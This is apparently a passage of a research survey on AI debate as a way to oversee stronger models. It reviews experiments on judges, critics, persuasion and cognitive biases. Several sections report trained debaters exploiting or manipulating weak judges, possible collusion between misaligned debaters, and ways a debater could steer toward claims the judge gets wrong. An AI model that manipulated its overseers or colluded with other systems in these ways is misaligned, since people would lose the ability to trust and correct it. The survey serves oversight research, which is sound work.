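Kenton and colleagues conclude that convincing a judge of the truth is considerably harder to learn than pointing out mistakes or exploiting the judge's blind spots. In normal debate training, the critic has only the easier job, because it always argues that the solution is wrong. No version of the experiment rewarded the critic solely for finding real mistakes, so the comparison relies partly on what critics did in normal debates. Those critics learned to point out steps that the solver had skipped or failed to justify, which convinced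 the judge.

Part of the difficulty is that the judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, and a solution with a faulty step can still end with the right number. Even if the critic identifies a real mistake, the judge may have to solve the problem independently to find out whether the mistake made the answer wrong. In Irving and colleagues' example of the cat and the dog, refuting one claim was enough to settle the question, but this is less likely in a debate about the final answer to a math problem.

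*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found that untrained critics reliably help only if they are better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. Kenton and colleagues' results suggest that training can give a critic this ability, but that the critic also needs a judge who will take its criticism into account.

### When the critic exploits the judge

Kenton and colleagues compare their study with a similar one that Wells and others ran at about the same time. Wells's team also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics with a weaker judge. Both debaters were copies of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-30B, and the judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The team also trained solvers without a critic, using rewards from either the judge or the answer key.

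The solver became more accurate under every method. With the weak judge, debate produced a more accurate solver than the judge's feedback alone but a less accurate one than the answer key, though each method was run only once. The judge got worse during training. The critic learned to attack every solution, and in debates with a rebuttal the judge rejected more and more correct ones. The same thing happened more gradually when the judge was as capable as the debaters.

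The solver could improve while the judge was getting worse, as long as the judge still accepted correct solutions more often than incorrect ones. Suppose the judge accepts only 10% of correct solutions and 2% of incorrect ones. It is wrong about most correct solutions, but a correct solution still receives five times as much reward on average as an incorrect one. The reward disappears only if the critic becomes so persuasive that the judge rejects everything.

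Kenton and colleagues came close to that outcome in preliminary runs without a word limit. The critic wrote increasingly long arguments and won almost every debate, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that the solver's accuracy collapsed. The word limit prevented this. Accuracy remained stable at all three limits, although critics allowed 150 words were more aggressive and sometimes dominated.

The two teams reached different conclusions about exploitation partly because of this limit and partly because of their tasks. Wells's solver could already answer most of its easier problems. Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells's team handicapped it by limiting how long it could reason. They consider their own setup closer to how developers would use debate because its solver and critic both had more left to learn.

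### Less exploitation, but still the expected outcome

Kenton and colleagues report that debate training reduces exploitation of the judge, but also that it probably leads to exploitation by default. These claims are compatible because they concern different debaters.

Without a critic, the solver exploits the judge by getting it to accept wrong answers. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, one manipulative tactic appeared in about 90% of solutions when the solver was 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by the 60% mark. The judge's explanations also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the solver did not develop the same tactics, though it still took shortcuts. A critic gains from exposing an attempt to manipulate the judge, so the attempt is less likely to succeed.

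But the critic also has an incentive to exploit the judge by getting it to reject correct answers. The critic can read the solution before it writes, while the solver must prepare for any criticism. Brown-Cohen and Kenton see some benefit in this advantage, because the solver must produce an overwhelmingly convincing solution. Still, they found that even critics with a word limit made many superficial attempts to sway the judge.

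Exploiting the judge also carries over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. When the reward came from the answer key, the solver did much better on its training problems than on new ones, but the difference was smaller when the reward came from the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge may have the same weaknesses on every problem, whereas each problem requires somewhat different mathematics. If so, the model could learn to exploit the judge on every problem after training on only a few where doing so raises its reward.

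Several other changes failed to help. Asking the judge to pick the better of two solutions led to faster exploitation than showing it one. This does not necessarily conflict with the success of double consultancy, because Arnesen and colleagues used that method only to judge consultants after training, never to reward them during it. Making the solver number its steps lowered its peak accuracy. In preliminary tests, a critic that did not learn alongside the solver was no better than no critic.

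The word limit is an imperfect remedy because it also restricts honest critics. A subtle mistake may take more than 150 words to explain, and a critic that cannot explain it within the limit will lose to a wrong solution. Training the judge, as Radhakrishnan did, requires an answer key, which developers will lack for the questions where they most need debate. Kenton and colleagues suggest looking for better rules or using stronger judges. They also warn that judges may find it harder to tell a sound argument from a merely plausible one on questions of value or opinion than in mathematics.

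All these methods assume the debaters want to win. Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out that, even in theory, debate gives an accurate signal only if both AI systems try as hard as they can. Two systems that were already misaligned could cooperate to fool the judge instead of exposing each other. Brown-Cohen and Kenton therefore propose starting training with models that do not yet collude, so that the reward for winning can keep them competing.

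## Debater skill when the judge can see the whole problem

Most of the evidence that better debaters help the judge comes from hidden-text tasks, which may make skilled debaters look more useful than they are. In these tasks, verified quotations give the judge information about the story that the judge cannot get any other way, so a debater who finds better quotations leaves the judge better informed even if the judge cannot follow the arguments. When the judge can read the whole problem, debaters can add only reasoning, which the judge has to check.

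Hidden texts also make it easy to overlook the difference between task ability, which is how well a debater can work out the right answer, and persuasive ability, which is how well the debater can get a judge to pick the assigned answer. Nearly anyone who reads a story carefully can answer questions about it, so debaters on those tasks differ mainly in how well they find evidence and argue. On a hard science question, the honest debater may not know that its answer is correct, or may know but be unable to convince the judge.

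### Nine tasks

Kenton and colleagues ran the broadest test of debate on problems the judge could see in full. Khan and colleagues had already tested debate on a few such problems and found that it was no better than letting the judge answer alone. But their judge was the same model as the debaters, so it had little to learn from them. Kenton and colleagues added weaker judges and used 128 questions from each of nine tasks.

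| What the judge can see | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The question, but not the article the debaters have | QuALITY stories; Wikipedia articles; graduate-level science questions with an expert's explanation as the article |
| The whole problem, in text | Exam questions from many subjects; school mathematics; formal logic; questions that invite common misconceptions; the same science questions without the explanation |
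| The whole problem, including a picture | College-level questions about images |

In the main experiment, two copies of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro debated for three rounds, choosing each argument from four drafts. Judgments were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, but Kenton and colleagues call consultancy a weak baseline. A judge who answers alone is harder to beat. On the five text tasks where the judge could see the whole problem, whether debate beat this baseline depended on the judge.

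| Judge | Accuracy with debate, compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Lower |
| GPT-3.5 | Higher (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No clear difference (p = 0.10) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Lower |

Kenton and colleagues think Gemma 7B was too weak to learn from a debate, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was as capable as the debaters. The two judges between them in ability are the best stand-ins for a person supervising a stronger system, and debate helped them little or not at all. It also made no clear difference on the picture questions. On the hidden-article tasks, debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B, though judges did better still when they could read the article.

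### Ratings for five debaters

To test whether better debaters would help more, Kenton and colleagues calculated Elo ratings for five debaters: Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Gemini 1.5 Pro choosing from four drafts. The debaters wrote only opening arguments, and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged them. The ratings cover just the eight text tasks because only Gemini 1.5 Pro could read images.

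Kenton and colleagues sampled 512 pairings, equally from each dataset. If these were spread evenly over the ten possible pairs of debaters, each pair met about 50 times, less than a tenth as often as in Khan and colleagues' tournament. The ratings are also on a slightly different scale, because they divided rating differences by 500 instead of 400. A 100-point lead therefore means an expected win rate of 61% instead of 64%.

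All five debaters were more persuasive when they argued for the correct answer. On tasks where the judge could not see the article, judges were more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings, and the advantage of arguing for the correct answer seemed to grow slightly with rating. When the judge could see the whole problem, the ratings were closer together, judge accuracy varied less, and this advantage showed no clear trend. Kenton and colleagues describe the overall link between rating and accuracy as weakly promising. They suspect that the stronger link Khan and colleagues found may not extend far beyond QuALITY.

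Gemini 1.5 Pro knows more science than Gemma 7B and also writes better arguments, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of persuasive ability. The best test of that effect is to compare Gemini 1.5 Pro with and without choosing the most persuasive of four drafts, because its scientific knowledge stays the same. The extra drafts seemed to raise its rating but did not significantly raise judge accuracy. Choosing from four drafts is weak selection, so much greater persuasiveness could still improve accuracy. Even so, Kenton and colleagues consider the result a mildly bad sign for training models to win debates, since choosing the most persuasive draft roughly approximates such training.

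### Right arguments that the judge did not use

Kenton and colleagues also read 24 debates in which the judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, picked the wrong answer to a problem it could see in full. Half were about logic puzzles, where the task is to decide whether a list of invented facts implies a conclusion. The judge's logical mistakes caused 11 of these 12 errors. The honest debater had often identified the flaw in the opponent's argument, but the judge did not use this point.

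The other 12 debates were about common misconceptions. In six, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater interpreted it in a way that supported the wrong answer. The judge was inattentive in two and made a logical mistake in one. Another was impossible to settle without outside information, and the honest debater argued poorly in the remaining two.

Poor honest debating therefore explains only three of the 24 errors. In the hidden-text studies, the honest side used its evidence poorly in roughly half to two thirds of the misjudged debates. The samples are small and the researchers used different categories, but the difference makes sense because an honest debater with a hidden text can win by finding the right passage, while one arguing about a logic puzzle can find the exact mistake and still lose. More task ability would not have helped in most of the logic debates, though a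 clearer explanation might have if this judge could have followed it.

Task ability matters more directly when debaters choose their own side. To test this, Kenton and colleagues compared debates in which one debater defended the answer it would have given by itself with consultancies in which the consultant did the same. The debater's answer was correct on 88% of the hidden-article questions, 84% of the visible text questions and 71% of the picture questions. Judges caught far more wrong answers with debate than with consultancy, but they also rejected a few more correct ones.

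A more capable debater leaves fewer errors to catch, so the second effect can outweigh the first. Suppose that a model is right 84% of the time. In consultancy, the judge accepts 95% of its correct answers and rejects 20% of its wrong ones. In debate, the judge accepts 85% and rejects 50%. Debate catches two and a half times as many errors, but overall accuracy falls from 83% to 79%:

0.84 × 0.95 + 0.16 × 0.20 ≈ 0.83

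0.84 × 0.85 + 0.16 × 0.50 ≈ 0.79

On the hidden-article tasks, judges were more accurate overall with this kind of consultancy than with debate. Debate may still be the better choice if accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a correct one.

### Code debates for people who cannot program

A team at New York University tried to make the debaters much better at the task than the human judges. The judges, who had no programming experience, saw a short program, an input and two possible outputs, and had to decide which output the program would produce. GPT-4 had made up the incorrect output. Either two language models debated or one acted as a consultant, and the judge could also search the web.

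The team ran two pilots, each with ten debates and ten consultancies. The five judges had all worked on Khan and colleagues' experiments. In the first pilot, GPT-4-Turbo argued about easy programs. It could work out what they did but could not defend a false output convincingly. One program counted the sentences that begin with the word "I". For the input "Hello world" the answer is obviously zero, but a consultant had to argue that it was one. It failed to convince the judge with the claim that the text met the condition in an abstract, metaphorical sense.

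The second pilot used harder programs and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. Claude refused to help when its instructions hinted at lying, so the team removed every such hint. To make the arguments more concrete, the team gave the models a step-by-step record of what the program did, and had another copy of Claude alter the record to support the false answer. The models still made obvious mistakes, such as one consultant's claim that 14 is less than 5. Honest debaters and consultants also made too many mistakes, because the programs were difficult for the models too.

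The team abandoned the experiment in this form. They did not count it as a failure of debate, because judges were already so accurate with a single consultant that an opponent had little deception to expose. A valid test would have needed models that could both understand the programs and lie about them persuasively. The models understood the easy programs but could not lie about them persuasively, and they did not understand the hard ones well enough to do either. The team thought models not trained to be honest might do better.

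### When the critic knows more than the judge

*When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, describes in plain language the experiments in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. The experiments avoid the problem of debaters who are reluctant to lie by letting them take the side they believe. One copy of a model, the proposer, solves a problem and defends its solution. Another copy, the critic, decides whether it agrees and explains why. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. In the baseline, the proposer defends its solution without a critic. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a model has to infer a rule from examples of coloured grids.

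The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which averages a score for identifying correct solutions and a score for identifying incorrect ones. If 75 of 100 solutions are correct, a judge that accepts all 100 is right 75% of the time but has a macro-F1 of only 43%. They also reviewed the judges' correct verdicts to see how often the judge had checked the solution for itself.

| Debater / judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain in macro-F1 from adding a critic | Judge checked, without critic | Judge checked, with critic |
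|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% | 65% | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63% | 13% | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61% | 29% | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% | 59% | 1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% | 52% | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

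Only the first three of the five gains are statistically significant. Being better at solving problems is evidently not enough for a debater to help. The critic in the last pair did not help, even though that pair's gap in solving ability was 13 points, compared with nine for the first pair.

The pairs that benefited differed from the others in a more specific task ability, how well the critic could tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. In the three pairs that benefited, the critic was better at this than the judge was when the judge saw only the solution. In the other two, the critic and the judge were about equally good at it, so copying the critic's verdicts would not have helped the judge.

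The judge also had to check what the critic claimed. In one programming task, the program had to build a tree, a branching structure of items, whose branch sizes all added up to a given number. The proposer's solution accepted some impossible requests. Without a critic, the judge tried the supplied examples, found no problem and approved the solution. The critic pointed out that the sum for a tree of n items is at least 2n − 1. With three items the sum must be at least five, but the program accepted a requested sum of three. The judge worked through this case and rejected the solution.

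In one debate with the gpt-oss models, the judge rejected a correct criticism. The critic noticed that a program gave the wrong output when its input was zero. The judge confidently dismissed the objection, wrongly claiming that the program treated zero as a special case. The critic had the task ability and its message was clear, but the judge didn't read the code closely enough.

Five pairs are too few to show which condition matters more. The pairs that did not benefit from debate met neither condition, and they were also the least capable. Even where debate helped, the judge scored within three points of the critic, so a judge that copied the critic without checking would have done about as well. A judge that checked reliably could have outscored the critic by rejecting its mistakes.

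A rerun with a stronger judge supports the view that the critic's task ability set the limit. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports results for the same code debates with the larger Qwen model as judge, and with simpler instructions that no longer told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence.

| Judge | Instructions | Macro-F1 without critic | Macro-F1 with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
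| Qwen3.5-35B | Original | 69.2% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Simpler | 77.4% | 84.7% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Original | 80.5% | 83.7% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Simpler | 82.0% | 83.9% |

Scores with a critic hardly change, while scores without one rise by up to 13 points. About half of the original 14-point gain came from instructions that made the smaller judge worse at working alone. The researchers therefore treat seven points as the more reliable estimate for this pair.

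A second consultant with its own solution did not substitute for a critic. The smaller Qwen judge, Qwen3-4B, did significantly worse with two consultants than with one. Rebuttals also made little difference. For the three pairs that benefited, judges who read only the critic's first message reached the same verdict as judges of the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases.

None of these comparisons varied persuasive ability on its own. The critics got no reward for winning and could agree with the proposer whenever they thought the solution was correct. The results show that an honest critic with better judgment can help, but not what happens when a critic becomes more persuasive but its judgment stays the same.

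### Two experts who sincerely disagree

A debater can argue honestly for a wrong answer if it believes the answer is right. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied such cases in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. They asked pairs of strong models expert-level questions in science and other subjects, and kept 620 on which the two models disagreed and exactly one was right. The pairs were GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges were two much weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

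In the debates, each model had to defend its original answer for up to five turns. The researchers compared debate with two consultants who argued separately, and with a collaborative method in which the models looked for the source of their disagreement and could change their minds.

| What the judge received | Average judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| No help | 19.6% |
| A debate | 49.2% |
| Two separate consultants | 57.0% |
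| A collaborative discussion | 62.1% |

Most of debate's large improvement over no help comes from narrowing the choice to two answers. A judge could be right 50% of the time by tossing a coin between them. With every method, judges were right less often than the 64.6% a developer would achieve by always trusting the better model of each pair.

In these debates, one side had the task ability to answer the question and the other did not, but the judge could not tell which was which. Jiang and colleagues suggest that following several rounds of argument may have been too demanding for a weak judge on the hardest questions. The judge had an easier task in the collaborative method, since the two models agreed in at least 96% of cases and GPT-4o-mini almost always accepted their shared answer. The method's success therefore depended on whether the mistaken model switched to the right answer. The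 researchers assume that the models cooperate in good faith, and the method gives the judge little protection if the models are dishonest or agree on a mistake.

Debate did better relative to the collaborative method when the judge was more capable. For GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, debate trailed the collaborative method by about six points with the weakest judges but led it by about three or four with stronger ones.

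*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* also found that the effect of debate depended on the judge. Debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 helped human judges. Among the model judges, GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that fall could be due to chance (p = 0.068). The debaters' task ability and persuasive ability were the same for every judge, so neither can explain the difference.

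### A widening gap between judge and debaters

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied how oversight changes as the supervised model becomes more capable than its supervisor. They measured general ability by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

Each model then received one rating as a judge of debates and another as a debater. The debaters counted as the system being supervised, which won if the judge picked the wrong answer. On questions about common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges, but debates between more capable models were neither easier nor harder to judge. The pattern was similar on logic puzzles and QuALITY stories.

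Engels and colleagues find this encouraging, because it suggests that very persuasive debaters may not overwhelm a good judge. But Khan and colleagues found that better debaters made judges more accurate. If that had happened in this study, the debaters' ratings should have fallen as their general ability rose. The ratings stayed flat, even on the hidden-text task where Khan and colleagues had seen the benefit.

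The researchers also estimated the chance of success if models supervised one another in a chain, where a trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which then supervises a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so a chain of two steps that each worked 72% of the time would work 52% of the time. The researchers chose the number of steps that gave the best chance of success.

For a system 400 points above the first supervisor, the estimated chance of success was 51.7% with debate, compared with 13.5% for finding a hidden opponent in the party game Mafia, 10.0% for spotting malicious code and 9.4% for stopping a simulated escape. Debate's lead comes mostly from its easier baseline, because a debate judge who guesses is right 50% of the time, while guessing almost never works in the other games. The estimated chance of success generally fell as the gap between system and supervisor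 grew, approaching 50% for debate.

These figures come from lines fitted to existing models, not from real chains of supervision. Chatbot Arena ratings also mix task ability with persuasive ability, since a model can win votes by knowing more or by writing answers that people like. A flat debater rating could mean that neither ability affected the judge, or that greater knowledge helped the judge about as much as greater persuasiveness hurt.

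## Skilled arguments and the judge's biases

A debater can become more persuasive by finding better evidence or by exploiting the judge's biases. Many people favour longer answers, for example, and most more readily accept claims that fit their existing beliefs. An argument that exploits such a bias can win for a false answer as well as for a true one. The models trained to win debates learned to exploit other models, so their results are little evidence of how debaters would exploit people. Experiments with human judges have since tested how persuasive current models are, what happens when one side exploits a bias, and whether debate can correct a judge who starts out wrong.

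### More persuasive than champion debaters

Current models are more persuasive in writing than some of the world's best debaters. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people in total. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a policy for the United Kingdom from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was a person or a model. A control group chatted with a model about something other than politics.

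The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. They chose the policies, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The AI persuaders included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

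| Human persuaders | Rise in agreement, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Online workers who did best in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

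In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave about 21 pence more than the control group, compared with about 7 pence more for those who had talked to canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. These limits also reduced its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Groups of persuaders who made more claims changed people's minds more, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Participants who heard a larger share of inaccurate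 claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up.

These experiments measure only persuasion, because the policies have no correct answer. The persuader had no opponent, so the closest comparison is with consultancy. An opponent could point out false claims, but might not have room to answer dozens of them. Several debate experiments capped each argument at 100 to 150 words, which may have prevented debaters from making the large number of claims that makes current models so persuasive.

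The AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants whom the researchers surveyed again, typically ten months later. This decline matters less in a debate, where the judge decides straight away.

### Debates rewritten to exploit a bias

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a debater can win by exploiting a bias. The experiment used four detective stories with known solutions. One AI debater accused the culprit, and the other accused an innocent suspect whom many readers had thought guilty. Each side made three speeches, and the judge had not read the story.

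In one story, a diamond necklace disappears during a cocktail party. The culprit is a guest whose pointed heels leave dents in the carpet. The dishonest debater accuses a colonel whose baggy suit has pockets large enough to hide the necklace.

The researchers produced one plain debate for each story and 16 versions in which one side argued in a style meant to exploit a bias. The four styles relied on first impressions, length, technical language or faulty reasoning. Half of the rewritten versions favoured the honest side and half the dishonest side. The researchers told the debaters not to invent facts.

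The researchers analysed the verdicts of 369 people, who each judged one debate.

| Side that exploited a bias | Judges | Chose the first speaker | Chose the second speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 72 | 71% | 29% |
| First speaker | 148 | 67% | 33% |
| Second speaker | 149 | 50% | 50% |

Liu and colleagues estimate that exploiting a bias moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that did it (p = 0.002). That is half of the 17-point difference between the last two rows. Comparison with the plain debates suggests that only the second speaker gained, since first speakers did slightly better without exploiting a bias. But only 72 people judged plain debates, so this could be chance. None of the four styles had a statistically significant effect on its own.

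Judges of the rewritten debates chose the manipulative side 59% of the time. But according to the published figures, their accuracy was about 51%, the same as for the plain debates, because the manipulation helped the honest side as often as it helped the dishonest side. Assuming equal numbers of judges saw each case, they were right about 60% of the time when the honest side was manipulative and 43% of the time when the dishonest side was.

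The danger to a debate therefore depends on how large an advantage the honest side starts with. The estimated effect multiplies a debater's odds of winning by 1.44, or about 64 Elo points. The human debaters in New York had an advantage of about 290 points when they argued for the correct answer. If the dishonest side there had gained 64 points and the honest side nothing, judge accuracy would have fallen from 84% to about 78%. In the plain detective debates, judges were right only about half the time, so the honest side had no advantage to begin with.

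The experiment did not measure how well people would have done without a debate, so debate may still have helped those judges. The stories also differed in difficulty, and among judges who explained their decisions, accuracy ranged from 72% on the easiest story to 29% on the hardest.

The experiment's selection procedure made manipulation more likely to work. The researchers showed each rewritten debate to six language models and kept it only if at least one switched its verdict to the manipulative side and none switched away from it. Otherwise they generated a new version. This resembles best-of-N sampling, with several models as the selectors.

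They also left the other side's speeches unchanged when they rewrote one side of a debate. The opponent was still answering the plain argument, so it could not point out a new fallacy or complain about jargon. The experiment therefore tests whether judges can resist manipulation without help, but a main purpose of debate is to provide that help. An opponent who could respond might have reduced the effect.

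### Confidence and experience gave no protection

After the verdict, Liu and colleagues asked the judges about their confidence and background. The most confident judges, those who chose 6 or 7 on a seven-point scale, were right less than half the time. In the rewritten debates, each extra point of confidence was associated with 19% higher odds that a judge had chosen the manipulative side (p = 0.048).

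Experience judging or taking part in debates did not consistently protect judges either, and neither did familiarity with the particular bias. Judges who knew detective stories and puzzles well were right 42% of the time, compared with 58% for those who did not. However, the judges' experience was self-reported. The New York judges had spent months practising both roles in the same kind of debate and learned the correct answer after each one, which may be better preparation than debating in general.

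Of the judges who read a rewritten debate, 55% said they had noticed bias, compared with 49% of those who read a plain one. Only 30% correctly named the manipulative side. These judges chose that side 48% of the time, while the others chose it 63% of the time. Recognising manipulation may have helped them resist it, but they named the side after giving their verdict, and a judge who has just rejected an argument may be more likely to call it biased. The judges who named the correct side were also no more accurate in their verdicts than the others.

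In the story about the necklace, 29 of the 34 judges who based their decision on physical evidence were right, compared with 4 of the other 16 who gave reasons. But in the easiest story, judges who mentioned physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest. Across all the stories, they were as likely as the other judges to choose the manipulative side.

Liu and colleagues also report that judges were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, which they treat as a bias towards the first speaker. However, the speaking order was the same in every version of a story, and the honest side appears to have spoken first in the two stories that judges found easiest. The difference may therefore come more from the stories than from the order. To find out, the researchers would have to run the same debates with the speaking order reversed.

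### Judges who start with a false belief

A mistaken belief about the subject may also bias a judge. Carro and Mester, who had earlier studied models arguing against their own views, led an experiment on this problem in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They chose ten developments in science and technology and recruited judges so that roughly half held a true general belief about the topic and half a false one.

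For example, a judge might believe that nobody has ever built a working supersonic aircraft. In a debate about United States policy in the 1970s, one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argues that the country banned supersonic passenger flights and so restricted an existing market. The other argues that the country paid for some exploratory research and then lost interest. The second answer is false, but the judge's mistaken belief makes it easier to accept.

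Debate made these judges about 16 percentage points more accurate, but consultancy did not help. The researchers also tested whether people could apply what they had learned to a different question on the same topic. After the debate, 58.4% answered that question correctly, which was not significantly better than guessing.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) found a similar benefit for factual claims about COVID-19, a subject about which people have stronger beliefs. Debate improved judges' accuracy by 10% more than consultancy did. Judges with mainstream beliefs gained 15.2%, but sceptical judges who had started out wrong gained only 4.7%. A later version of the study adds claims about climate change.

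Results for model judges were less consistent. In the experiment by Carro, Mester and others, GPT-5.2 became more accurate after reading the debates, but the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. The researchers also instructed some models to hold a true or a false belief. After a debate, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose from 91% to 93% with a true belief and fell from 13% to 8% with a false one, so the debate seems to have strengthened the belief it was given. But Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with a false belief rose from 4% to 20%.

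However, assigning a model a belief is a poor imitation of actually holding one. The models had instructions to answer from a certain point of view, but also to change their minds if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. A model that kept its answer may have been unconvinced, or may just have been following the first instruction. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, model judges with human-like personas were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for people and 69.8% for models without personas.

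### Why debate can help some judges and mislead others

Judges were biased in all three experiments, but researchers deliberately exploited the bias only in the detective experiment, where they designed one side's arguments around a known weakness in human judgment. In the two experiments on beliefs, both debaters argued for their assigned answers. Carro's team did not tell the debaters what the judge believed, so a debater could not aim its arguments at a particular judge's mistake.

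Errors in earlier experiments also suggest that ordinary debaters rarely win this way. Khan and colleagues examined the debates that people had misjudged and found that a mistaken intuition was a cause in only 5% of them, while weak arguments from the honest side were far more common. Kenton and colleagues found that nearly all the wrong verdicts in the logic debates they examined came from the judge's own logical mistakes.

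A debater trained to win would have more reason to look for the judge's weaknesses. Liu and colleagues told their models which styles to use, so their experiment does not show whether training would produce the same behaviour in debates with human judges. If training did, both debaters would probably learn the behaviour, and their gains would cancel out if they were equal.

A false belief about the subject, by contrast, favours only one of the two answers. If a judge believes supersonic aircraft never existed, the dishonest debater can build on that belief, while the honest debater has to overcome it. More skill at playing to the judge's beliefs would help the dishonest side more. On a question where the judge's belief is true, the same skill would help the honest side. Its overall effect on accuracy would depend on which kind of question comes up more often, and a debater may be able to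 influence that.

### Errors a dishonest debater can look for

*Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) argues that systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win. In a recursive debate, such as the later physics debates at OpenAI, the judge decides only one small claim. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, their position is that the judge must perform well even on the worst claim that a debater can steer the debate towards, not just on average.

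To see why, suppose that a judge is wrong about 10% of small claims. If these errors are random, the judge can reconsider each claim three times and take the majority answer, which reduces the error rate to about 3%. If the judge is always wrong about the same 10% of claims, reconsidering changes nothing. A dishonest debater who can choose among 20 unrelated claims then has an 88% chance that at least one of them is a claim the judge gets wrong:

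1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88

To exploit a judge's error, a debater would need to know which claim the judge gets wrong, and the rest of the argument would have to depend on that claim. But a model that has debated in front of the same judge thousands of times may learn where the judge makes mistakes.

None of this section's experiments with human judges tested this. Their debaters defended fixed answers and could not search for a claim that suited them, so the results show how judges perform on average.

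### Panels of judges

Voudouris and his co-authors suggest that a jury could help if its members have different biases, because a claim that misleads one judge may not mislead the others. If each judge is right 60% of the time and their errors are unrelated, a majority vote among three judges is right about 65% of the time, and among seven about 71%. If all the judges make the same mistakes, the vote is right only 60% of the time, regardless of the jury's size.

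Carro's team tested several kinds of panel, including one that combined human judges' individual answers into group votes afterwards. After a debate, a simple majority vote was right 62.5% of the time, and a vote that gave more weight to confident judges was right 65.3% of the time. The researchers call these the best results of any method they tried with people. But the same judges were right 61.3% of the time individually after reading a debate, so voting added only one to four percentage points.

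Letting people discuss the debate with one another did not improve their accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1% after discussion with two language models, but that difference could easily be chance.

Giving confident judges more weight is also risky if a debater is trying to manipulate them. In this experiment, judges who were at least 75% confident were right 74% of the time, so the extra weight was justified. But in the detective debates, the most confident judges were right less than half the time. A debater who can make judges confident in a false answer would gain more from a weighted vote than from a simple one.

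For model judges, the researchers compared panels of copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with panels drawn from five different models. They instructed some judges in each panel to hold a true belief and others to hold a false one. Half of the panels had a majority with the true belief, so accuracy started close to 50% in several of them.

| Panel | Accuracy before discussion | Accuracy after discussion |
|---|---|---|
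| Three copies that had to agree | 49.0% | 44.0% |
| Seven copies that did not have to agree | 50.9% | 48.1% |
| Seven judges from different models | 58.3% | 64.3% |

The first and last of these changes are statistically significant. In the panels of seven copies, judges tended to give in to the majority, and those in the minority abandoned a correct answer more often (17% of the time) than an incorrect one (9%). In the panels of different models, they abandoned a correct answer 11% of the time and an incorrect one 28% of the time. The judges in these mixed panels also had different personas, so the researchers cannot tell whether the models or the personas made the difference.

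Increasing the panel from three judges to seven did not by itself make it significantly more accurate. *SLMJury* (2026), which tested how well small language models decide whether an answer is correct, also found that the strongest judges made mostly the same mistakes. As a result, the best of ten three-judge juries was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge. Having the judges debate each other was less accurate than using the strongest one alone.

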